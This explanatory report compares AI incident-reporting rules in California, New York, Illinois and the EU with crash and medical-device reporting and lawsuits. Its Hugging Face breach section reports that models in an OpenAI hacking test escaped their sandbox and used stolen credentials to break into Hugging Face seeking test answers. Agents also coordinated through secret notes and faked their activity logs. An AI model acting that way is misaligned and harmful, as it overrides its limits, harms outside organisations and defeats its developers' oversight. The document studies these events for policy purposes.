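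These reports go to the authority that supervises products in the country where the incident occurred. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the European Commission immediately whether or not it has acted. The provider has to investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The three American laws contain no such rule, even though a developer can alter a model or its system prompt in minutes and make the original behaviour hard to reproduce.

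Guides to the law disagree on whether Article 73 took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* (2026) lists serious incident reporting as in force from that day. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

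Both can be right. The EU AI Act's *Article 113*, as amended in July 2026, postpones to those later dates the sections that determine which systems count as high-risk, but Article 73 is in a different chapter. On the most natural reading, providers of high-risk systems have had to report since August 2026, but no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027. In practice, the maker of a hiring tool gets a 16-month delay. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, attributes it to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. The European Commission's draft guidance on incident reports, announced in *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), doesn't resolve the point, because August 2026 was still the agreed start when it was issued.

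Some providers will report to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. These providers include many companies that build both a general-purpose model and the system that runs on it.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the amendment left it in place. It covers developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, which includes the main American frontier developers. They must track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports. A developer that has signed it sends a first report within two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The developer then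 updates the report at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and files a final version within 60 days after that.

Reports under the code should also contain much more detail than California requires. They should describe the chain of events, the harm and the victims, the model's involvement and the developer's response. They should also include a root cause analysis and any related pattern the developer has seen in its monitoring, such as near misses. The Act's confidentiality rules protect all of this information.

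| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Who receives the report | What officials must publish or send to lawmakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; any appropriate authority in an emergency | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Department of Financial Services; any appropriate authority in an emergency | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 |
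| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general; any appropriate authority in an emergency | Anonymised annual summary by 2029 |
| EU Article 73, in practice from December 2027 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority or AI Office | Nothing about individual incidents |
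| EU Article 55 and Code of Practice, in force | Developers of models with systemic risk | Serious incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code | AI Office | Nothing about individual incidents |

### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of how well its models could hack, using GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one unreleased model that was more capable. Sol was being released to the public in the same weeks, but OpenAI tested a version that customers never had, with the classifiers that block dangerous hacking switched off. The breach therefore came from an internal test, not from a product in use.

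OpenAI had confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated set of computers with no direct route to the internet. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the models found a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software for them, and used the flaw to reach an online machine. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials.

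Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. Only OpenAI could identify the source, and it did not connect the attack to its own test until days after Hugging Face had stopped it. OpenAI went public on 21 July. Anthropic disclosed other intrusions later that month, and the organisations it managed to reach had not noticed them.

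OpenAI later acknowledged that it had detected irregular activity as early as May. In late August, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported on records that OpenAI had let them examine. About 1,200 agents (copies of the models working on their own) had found a message board where agents left each other secret notes, and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

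The researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. At OpenAI's request, they agreed not to investigate whether its safeguards worked or how well it handled the incident. According to Mission Local, Reuters later linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website.

OpenAI did all of this although, in the state's view, SB 53 did not require it to report the breach. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing of Bauer-Kahan's committee that the breach "did not meet the threshold".

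Most of the definition clearly doesn't fit. The weights clause doesn't apply because no account mentions anyone gaining access to a frontier model's weights, and nobody died or suffered a bodily injury. The models did escape OpenAI's control, but the loss-of-control clause also requires a death or injury. The catastrophe clause comes closer because it covers autonomous cyberattacks, but nothing suggests damage near $1 billion.

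The remaining clause concerns deception. Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined it in July in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* and found each part uncertain. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it wasn't known then whether they had tried to hide it. They might just have used every means available to finish the task, which is not obviously deception.

The exception for tests probably doesn't help OpenAI, because it covers only tests designed to bring out the deceptive behaviour in question. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking inside a sandbox, and did not intend the models to deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation, but the exception is narrower than that.

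Arnold and Llerena thought the requirement of a materially increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest to satisfy. An incident with limited financial damage and no injuries is far less severe than one that kills 50 people. Any improvement in a model's abilities arguably raises the risk somewhat, so the clause must require more than that.

The state's answer was reasonable given what the public knew on 10 August. It became harder to defend when METR and Redwood Research reported the faked logs, because falsifying a log is a fairly direct way to deceive a developer and defeat its monitoring. The clause also concerns risk, so the small amount of actual damage doesn't settle whether it applies. Hundreds of agents coordinated an attack nobody had asked for, which is at least some evidence that a larger one is possible. Informed people could disagree about whether this shows a *material* increase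 in risk, and the developer makes that judgment first. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to tell the state about an event it has decided falls below the threshold.

A report would have added little, because OpenAI's public post of 21 July already contained more than the date and short description that the state requires.

The European code seems to fit the breach better, because its five-day deadline covers serious cybersecurity breaches and doesn't require an injury. It is less clear how the duty applies to a model that OpenAI had not yet put on the European market. If OpenAI did report to the AI Office, the confidentiality rules would normally keep the report from outsiders.

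### A suicide after conversations with a chatbot

The same American definition gives a starker result for a harm that has already killed people. Suppose that, over months of conversations, a frontier model encourages a user to take his own life, and he does.

Nobody has accessed or altered the model's weights. One death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe, and a hundred such deaths in separate conversations would probably not count as a single incident. The model hasn't deceived its developer or interfered with monitoring.

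Only the loss-of-control clause could apply, since it requires just one death. SB 53 doesn't define loss of control, but the law is about models that escape or resist the people running them. This model was answering messages on its developer's own servers, where the developer could have changed it or switched it off at any time, so the developer could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. A lawyer for the family might still argue that a model breaking its developer's rules on suicide is out of control in the ordinary sense.

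The death could be a serious incident under Article 55, because the Act covers harm that a system indirectly leads to. A developer that had signed the code would have 10 days to report once it knew of the death and had reason to suspect its model was involved. But the developer can't tell from its logs that the user has died, so it may first hear of the death from a reporter or the family's lawyer.

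A regulator that received such a report could compare it with others to check whether the same model was involved in several deaths. No American regulator receives these reports under the three state laws, so regulators have to learn about chatbots and suicide from complaints, the press or the courts.

### How published frameworks let outsiders allege a breach

SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. By the time they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results. Anyone can compare the two documents, and a mismatch may mean the developer has broken the law, even if nobody has been harmed.

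The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, made such an allegation in February 2026, just after OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high" under its own framework. According to Fortune, the group argued that this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by acting deceptively or hiding its abilities. The group alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them.

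OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model combined high hacking ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in its tests, that its internal safety advisers agreed, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

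The dispute is first about what the framework means, which outsiders can judge because they have the text. If OpenAI's reading is right, the next question is how autonomous the model was, which is much harder for outsiders to judge. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, and the Midas Project couldn't repeat the company's internal assessment. The Midas Project also can't take OpenAI to court under SB 53, because only the attorney general can sue for the penalties.

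A company can also make such allegations less likely by writing a vaguer framework. SB 53 specifies the topics a framework must address but mostly lets the developer choose its commitments. It is much harder for critics to show that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate measures" than a promise to apply a specific safeguard at a specific level of risk.

### Proposals for a wider duty

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours if a model acted autonomously in a way no user had requested, or if important controls failed, even if no one was hurt. But the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties. Wiener's claim is plausible, though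 OpenAI could have disputed whether the breach met that condition.

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but after the breach they publicly called for the state to strengthen SB 53. The change is understandable, because a company that has disclosed an embarrassing incident has an interest in making its competitors disclose theirs. Arnold and Llerena point out that under a mostly voluntary system, companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that keep quiet.

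They argue that a duty to report would be more useful if it were triggered by information likely to change officials' understanding of the risk. This could include unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and security failures. Theft of a model or loss of control would count even if nobody was injured. If the duty were triggered mainly by mass deaths or enormous damage, they say, a government would receive reports of events it would have heard of anyway.

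Arnold and Llerena also object that the present definition requires developers to know too much too early. A developer may need a long investigation to learn whether its model was deceptive or whether catastrophic risk has increased, yet under the current laws the answers determine whether the state hears about the event at all. They would prefer a simple early notice, followed by a fuller report once the developer has dealt with the emergency. Officials would have the power to investigate and ask for details, such as how long the developer took to detect the event and whether it had seen similar ones before.

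They also want models that companies use internally to get much more attention. These are often more capable than anything on sale and may run with fewer safeguards, as they did in OpenAI's test. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi, Singer and their colleagues similarly conclude that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### The case for a narrow threshold

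A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 wasn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. There are sensible reasons for that. Reports take time to write and read, and a 72-hour deadline falls when the developer's security staff are busiest. Descriptions of unfixed flaws also help attackers, so a state office that collects them becomes a target.

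The objection that reporting is burdensome is weak for the reports these laws now require, since a date and a short statement take perhaps an hour to write. It is stronger for the detailed reports that critics want, so Arnold and Llerena suggest slower deadlines for most events and would let companies combine and anonymise some of their reports. The security risk also depends on what a report contains. In an early notice, a company can state that a model entered another company's network without explaining how.

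Too many reports could be a more serious problem, because a small office might overlook the important ones. Anthropic's review of its test records shows that the number of reports depends heavily on the exact trigger. A duty to report every test with signs of internet access would have overwhelmed the state with 9.2 million reports, while a duty to report whenever a model enters someone else's system without permission would have produced four. The state laws would probably have produced no reports.

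A lower threshold would still miss the suicide, because no one's computer system was breached. Covering it would require a separate trigger, such as a death that the developer has reason to connect with its model. Such cases are harder to judge, because people who were already in danger also use chatbots, and a report might wrongly suggest that the model was to blame. Despite this difficulty, European rules require a report when a link is reasonably likely. Confidentiality is useful here because it protects the family as well as the company while officials investigate the cause.

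Newsom's office has told critics that California designed SB 53 to be updated as threats change. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. This requirement doesn't cover the definition of a critical safety incident. New York and Illinois require their agencies to include any recommended changes to the law in their annual summaries, which begin in 2028 and 2029.

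## Incident records: public databases, driverless cars and medical devices

California, New York and Illinois keep frontier developers' incident reports confidential, so anyone who wants to count AI harms has to use other records. The two best-known catalogues of AI incidents draw mostly on news reports. Makers of driverless cars and medical devices have had to report incidents to federal agencies for years, and the public can download much of what they file.

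### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database, a project of the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, dates from 2020. Anyone can submit a case. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, human editors then check whether an AI system was involved enough for the case to qualify. Human review produces better records than automated collection, but it is slower and favours English-language media and high-profile events.

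By mid-November 2026, the incident numbers on the AI Incident Database home page had reached 1828. In Incident 1828, AI agents run by a safety-testing firm tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, which published the account itself. Other recent entries are based on a hospital's notice to its patients and a Japanese city's announcement that its driverless bus had hit a stone wall. But most entries are based on journalists' reports, and Booth (2026), in TIME, describes the database as a crowd-sourced repository of media reports.

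The AI Incident Database's editors classify reports and don't investigate the events, so many entry titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 entries, concludes that some uncertainty about cause, severity and the extent of harm is unavoidable. An entry therefore shows that someone made a public allegation, which may or may not be right.

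Stanford HAI counts 362 incidents in the database for 2025, up from 233 in 2024. The editors have been adding entries faster, with 101 between August and October 2025, 108 in the next three months, 148 between May and July 2026, and about 210 in the three and a half months after that.

Some of this growth comes from the editors' own research. Reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search the local press and work backwards through earlier cases (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*). At least 15 of the 148 entries from May to July concern Kosovo. Without that search, the database would have contained far fewer of them, and Kosovo would have seemed to have few incidents. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

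The editors also add old events. The same batch includes a wrongful arrest from 2021 and a 2023 failure of Google's earthquake alerts. A chart of entries by date added would show both as part of a surge in 2026.

### The OECD monitor

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a monitor that relies on software instead of editors. A news service, Event Registry, scans more than 150,000 articles a day, groups those covering the same event, and passes on events that involve AI. A small language model filters out events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated. The models then label the individual articles, and the event takes the most common label. Another model writes the summary and records details such as the country and the type of harm.

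The last step is to merge duplicates. The software compares each new summary with the ten most similar ones already in the monitor and uses a model to determine whether they describe the same event. The monitor collects articles on an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event. The monitor could therefore count a death twice if the family later sues and the lawsuit makes the news.

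In early December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Nobody at the OECD independently verifies the articles behind these entries, and many entries involve no harm. Those for 2 December include Elon Musk's warning that AI could wipe out humanity and the Greek prime minister's advice to students about fake videos. The software classified both as hazards because each describes something that could plausibly happen. Readers looking for harms would need to exclude the hazards first.

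Even with hazards excluded, the monitor's entries include repeated stories. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Most of the apparent increase was in coverage. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

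The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and an open submission process. These would bring in some harms that no newspaper covered.

### What a rising count can mean

The number of entries in a news-based database depends on how much people use a system, how often it harms them, and how often a harm reaches the news:

entries = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose a database holds 10 entries about a medical chatbot in one year and 20 in the next. The three explanations below fit these counts equally well, and the numbers in them are also invented.

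| | Conversations | Harms per 10,000 conversations | Total harms | Share reported | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Year two, if coverage doubled | 10 million | 1 | 1,000 | 2% | 20 |
| Year two, if use doubled | 20 million | 1 | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| Year two, if the chatbot became more dangerous | 10 million | 2 | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |

Interpreting the rise requires a denominator, the number of conversations. If that number doubled, greater use can explain the rise. If it stayed at 10 million, the cause could be more news coverage or a more dangerous chatbot, and telling these apart requires a measure of harm that doesn't depend on the news. For example, reviewers could check a random sample of a million conversations each year. They would expect to find about 100 harms in both years if only coverage had changed, and about 200 in the second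 year if the chatbot had become more dangerous. Comparing the two databases wouldn't show which explanation was right, because a harm that no newspaper covered is usually missing from both.

The OECD uses a different denominator, the total amount of AI news. According to the monitor's front page, incidents and hazards have recently fallen as a share of that total. In an earlier presentation of the OECD system, the share was stable while the number rose. Dividing by AI news adjusts for the press's interest in AI but not for how much people use it. If reported harms double while total AI news triples because newspapers write more about AI companies' share prices and new chips, the share falls by a third.

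Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure self-harm linked to chatbots against a better estimate of chatbot use. They estimated that conversations in which users sought support grew faster than harmful ones, a pattern they label "mitigating", meaning that use is growing but harm per conversation is falling. When they allowed for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the use estimates, the probability of that label was 58.6%. The probability that harm per conversation was rising was 9.8%, and the remaining cases were too close to classify.

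The evidence for the improvement is weaker than this suggests. The estimate of harmful conversations is the number of relevant conversations multiplied by the share of bad replies in OpenAI's tests. Dividing it by the number of conversations gives the test scores back, so the apparent fall in harm per conversation is only OpenAI's own report that its newer models did better in those tests. That may well be true, but a real check would need a sample of actual conversations from several developers.

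### Reporting crashes: the Standing General Order

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, has required companies to report certain crashes, so it doesn't have to rely on news coverage. The requirement is set out in NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, which the agency has amended three times, most recently in 2025. The order applies only to the manufacturers, developers and operators it names, and each of them is responsible for reporting.

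The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, is meant to do all the driving within set conditions. A Level 2 driver assistance system steers and controls speed, but a person must watch the road throughout. A crash involving either kind of system can be reportable if the system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of the crash, so a company isn't exempt from reporting just because the system switched itself off right before impact.

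Companies must report a crash involving a Level 2 system if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or the car hits a vulnerable road user, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, they must also report crashes in which a vehicle needs towing or property damage exceeds a set threshold.

The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025. It gives companies five days to report the most severe crashes and lets them report the others monthly. It added the property damage threshold for less severe crashes of automated vehicles. It also ended most duplicate reports, scheduled updates, and the requirement to file every month even with nothing new to report. Companies must still send an update when they receive new information, but they don't have to look for it.

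The public can download the reports, but companies may ask NHTSA to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. Once a company makes a proper request, NHTSA withholds the field until the agency's chief counsel rules on it. Without the three fields, a reader may learn that a certain model hit a cyclist in a certain month, but not how it happened or whether the software has changed since.

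NHTSA's first release of the data, in June 2022, listed 392 crashes of Level 2 cars over about ten months, and 273 of the cars were Teslas. This doesn't show that Teslas were more dangerous, because Tesla's cars send data back to the company, which can learn of a crash almost at once. A manufacturer without such a connection may hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. NHTSA warns that a company with better data may report more crashes for this reason alone.

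By mid-2026 the files under the amended rules covered crashes reported up to 15 May. Crash rates still couldn't be calculated from these files alone, because companies don't have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. If one robotaxi company has 100 crashes in 50 million miles and another has 20 in 2 million (invented figures), the first has five times as many crashes but only a fifth of the crash rate. The public files would show only the crash counts. Some companies publish their mileage voluntarily, but the company with the best record has the most reason to do so.

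NHTSA also has to keep renewing its permission to collect the reports. In May 2026 it asked the White House budget office to reinstate approval for another three years, according to the agency's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

### Cruise, October 2023

A company can meet the deadline and still mislead the regulator. On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a person hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped. It didn't detect that she was underneath, and dragged her more than 20 feet as it tried to pull over. The Bend Bulletin's *Cruise admits to filing false report to sway federal probe* reports that her injuries were life-threatening and that she later settled with General Motors for millions of dollars.

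Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA, as the order required, but left out the dragging. It also tried to show the agency a video, but Legal Newsline reports that this presentation failed. Cruise employees later supplied video that showed the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video Cruise first showed it ended when the car stopped, and that it learned from another government agency that the car had then moved again. Cruise maintained that it had shown the department the whole video. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver, and Cruise soon stopped operating altogether.

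The omission came out within weeks because the car had recorded the event, more than one authority was asking about it, and officials compared what they had been told. If Cruise's written report had been the only evidence, the public record would have described a car that hit a pedestrian and stopped, a much less alarming failure. The pedestrian could have described the dragging, but she was in hospital with severe injuries.

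The federal penalties against Cruise took about a year. A report published in January 2024 disclosed that the Justice Department was investigating (Liedtke, 2024). In September, NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million for failing to report the incident fully (Transport Topics, *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*). In November, Cruise admitted to providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence a federal investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors hold off on a charge while the company meets set conditions (Claims Journal, 2024).

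The $2 million in federal fines was small for a company owned by General Motors, and losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. But the reporting duty was essential to the criminal case against Cruise for filing a false record, because it required the company to give a federal agency a written account.

### Medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports about medical devices in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. They normally have 30 days to report, or five if they need to act quickly to prevent a substantial risk to public health. Importers and facilities such as hospitals must also report certain events.

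Including malfunctions is a strength because the FDA can learn of a dangerous fault before it hurts anyone. But the system was set up when devices were mostly hardware, such as stents and hip implants, and it is poorly suited to AI.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the reports on 823 AI devices that the FDA had cleared. It found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products accounted for 63% of them, with 319 reports on a BioMérieux system that identifies microbes and 275 on a DarioHealth blood glucose monitor.

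Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. That is hard to reconcile with their breakdown, in which the four largest product categories account for 82%. The reports are highly concentrated by either figure, but the comparison with devices without AI is less reliable.

The concentration of reports is weak evidence of which products are dangerous. The two manufacturers may be more careful about reporting, and the database doesn't record how often people use each device. A hospital monitoring platform called WAVE had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Many of the glucose monitor's 275 reports described users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips.

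Much of the basic information is also missing, more often for AI devices than for devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Babic and colleagues' counts for the second row work out to 65%, not 73%, which is still well above 43%. The missing location matters particularly for AI because a model that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients.

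Even the completed fields can mislead. Two of the 943 reports are classified as deaths, but in both cases relatives indicated that the device wasn't to blame. One injury report concerned a heart scan that wrongly came back negative, and the company's investigation traced the error to a human analyst. Someone counting deaths and injuries in the database would attribute all three to AI.

The most important gap is in what counts as an event. Suppose a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out not to have it. That isn't necessarily a malfunction, since an 80% chance of disease leaves a 20% chance of no disease. But if the device gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 are ill, it is badly calibrated. No single patient's case shows this, so no doctor has a clear reason to file a report. The same is true of a tool that works less well for one ethnic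 group, or one so unhelpful that doctors ignore it.

Other studies also find few reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study of devices cleared up to July 2023, found adverse events on record for 5.2% of them and recalls for 5.8%. Companies must therefore have recalled some devices with no adverse event on record.

A 2026 study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, sorts reports published up to August 2024 into 27 types of problem. For each device, it records only whether a type of problem has ever come up, so hundreds of reports about the same fault in one product count once. It can't fully separate AI problems from those of ordinary software, because both fall into a single category.

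### What would carry over to chatbots and agents

The easiest part of NHTSA's approach to copy is its list of companies that must report. A regulator could list the few companies that run the most widely used chatbots, as NHTSA lists carmakers. These companies hold logs of most conversations, much as some carmakers receive data directly from their cars. Developers that release model weights can't see what other people's copies do, so they are more like carmakers that rely on owners to report crashes. A rule that ignored this difference would make the companies with the best monitoring look the most dangerous, because they would report more of their incidents.

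A clear trigger for reporting is harder to find for chatbots than for cars. An airbag either deploys or it doesn't, and the 30-second window settles whether the system was in use. But a chatbot user may die three weeks after the last conversation, or may have talked to two chatbots and a therapist in the meantime. A regulator could require a report whenever a company learns that a user has died or been admitted to hospital after discussing self-harm with its chatbot in, say, the previous 30 days. That would include many cases where the chatbot did nothing wrong or even helped. NHTSA accepts the same problem with cars, since companies must report a crash whether or not they agree that their system was at fault. But readers of crash reports have a rough idea of how often ordinary cars crash. To interpret chatbot reports, they would need to know how often people in distress who never used a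 chatbot die or are admitted to hospital.

Agents are a better fit for incident records, because entering another organisation's computers without permission, deleting someone's files or spending someone's money is a discrete event with a time and often a victim. The developer or deployer usually has a log of the agent's steps, much as Cruise had video. But the log can be unreliable. Agents in OpenAI's test faked parts of their activity logs, so an investigator would also want the affected organisation's records.

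AI developers could supply a better denominator for harm rates than carmakers do, because they can count conversations and tasks directly. The total number of conversations would be a poor choice, though, because if a billion people started using a chatbot for recipes, harm per conversation would fall even if users in crisis were no safer. The rate needs to cover only conversations of the relevant kind. Identifying them depends on classifiers, which make mistakes and differ between companies. A regulator could reduce the inconsistency by running the same classifier on a sample of conversations from every company.

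American regulators have much less power over chatbots than over cars. NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect and get unsafe vehicles repaired or taken off the road, and California could suspend Cruise's permits. Because officials had the authority to demand the video and could stop the cars, Cruise had a strong reason to cooperate once they started asking. Chatbots have no equivalent permit that regulators could suspend. State laws on frontier models require reports of a few extreme events, but they give the offices that receive those reports nothing like NHTSA's powers over defective cars.

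Even a strong investigator working from individual reports would miss failures that appear only across many users, such as a chatbot giving worse medical advice to women. For medical devices, Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers report every three months on significant changes to the training data or the conditions of use, and check whether similar patients get similar results. Chatbot developers could similarly report regular figures on how each version treats different groups of users. They update their models so often that a quarterly report might cover several versions. They would also be measuring their own models, so someone outside the company would still have to check a sample.

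## Lawsuits and state investigations

California officials learned the truth about the Cruise crash partly because they could revoke the company's permits. Someone hurt by a chatbot doesn't have that power but can sue, and a US court can then order the company to hand over its records.

### The stages of a civil case

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff (the person suing) says what happened and which laws the defendant broke. Complaints are normally public from the day they are filed, and often give outsiders their first detailed account of a harm. In chatbot cases, lawyers usually base the complaint on conversations saved on the victim's phone or account. The plaintiff hasn't yet seen the company's records, so may allege some things "upon information and belief", meaning the lawyers have some reason to think they are true.

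The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss. To rule on it, the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy. News that a judge has let a lawsuit proceed therefore doesn't mean the allegations are true.

The next stage is discovery, in which each side can demand documents, data and sworn testimony from the other. This is often the first time anyone outside the company can read its internal emails or question its engineers under oath. In one copyright case, a court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT logs. But a protective order usually stops the opposing lawyers from showing the material to anyone else.

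Some of the evidence in a lawsuit becomes public when a party attaches it to a filing that asks the judge to decide something important. US courts presume that the public may see what a judge relied on, so a company that wants such a document sealed has to give a reason, and newspapers can ask the judge to unseal it. At trial, witnesses testify in open court and the lawyers show the jury their exhibits. Only about one federal civil case in a hundred reaches trial. Most of the others end in dismissal or settlement.

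### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots that play fictional people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google in October 2024. Her complaint quoted the conversations, so the public could read what the chatbot had written to him.

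The defendants argued that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She let most of the case proceed, including claims that the app was a defectively designed product. She set a trial for November 2026.

The trial never took place. A court filing of 7 January 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with all the defendants, as Duffy reported for CNN. The defendants also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case for good cause, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

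A settlement can end disclosure because the plaintiff no longer needs the documents and the judge has nothing left to decide. Protective orders also commonly require lawyers to return or destroy the documents they received. After Garcia's settlement, the public had her allegations and a ruling on the law, but no trial record of what Character.AI's staff knew about suicidal users or when they knew it.

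Garcia had good reasons to accept, since a trial would have exposed her son's private life to cross-examination and she could have lost. Her suit had effects even without a verdict. CNN's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026) lists changes the company made after the lawsuits, including messages pointing users to mental health help and a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s.

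A settlement is less likely to prevent disclosure when other defendants remain. None remained in Garcia, where every defendant settled at once. In January 2026, a young woman who said that social media apps had addicted her settled with Snap and then, hours before jury selection, with TikTok. Neither company disclosed its terms. But Bloomberg Government's *TikTok Joins Snap Settling Youth Addiction Suit Before Trial* (2026) reports that her claims against Meta and YouTube continued, so those two companies still had to defend themselves in open court.

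### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI's parent company, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells itself. The company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

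A bankruptcy filing automatically halts creditors' actions against the company (Chambers, *Insolvency 2025*, 2025). If a family's suit is still open, the filing normally stops the whole case against the company, including discovery. The family then files a claim, alongside the other creditors, for a share of whatever money is left. The early filings that Bot Mutiny reviewed didn't explain how Character.AI's remaining lawsuits would be treated. If Garcia had not settled, the filing would probably have halted her case against the company about a month before trial.

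The halt doesn't automatically protect other defendants, such as a company's founders or a business partner. It also has an exception for governments enforcing safety or consumer protection laws, although they can't use it to collect money. A state can therefore continue a case when the families can't. One such case is *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc*, which Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman filed against the company and both founders within days of the January settlement.

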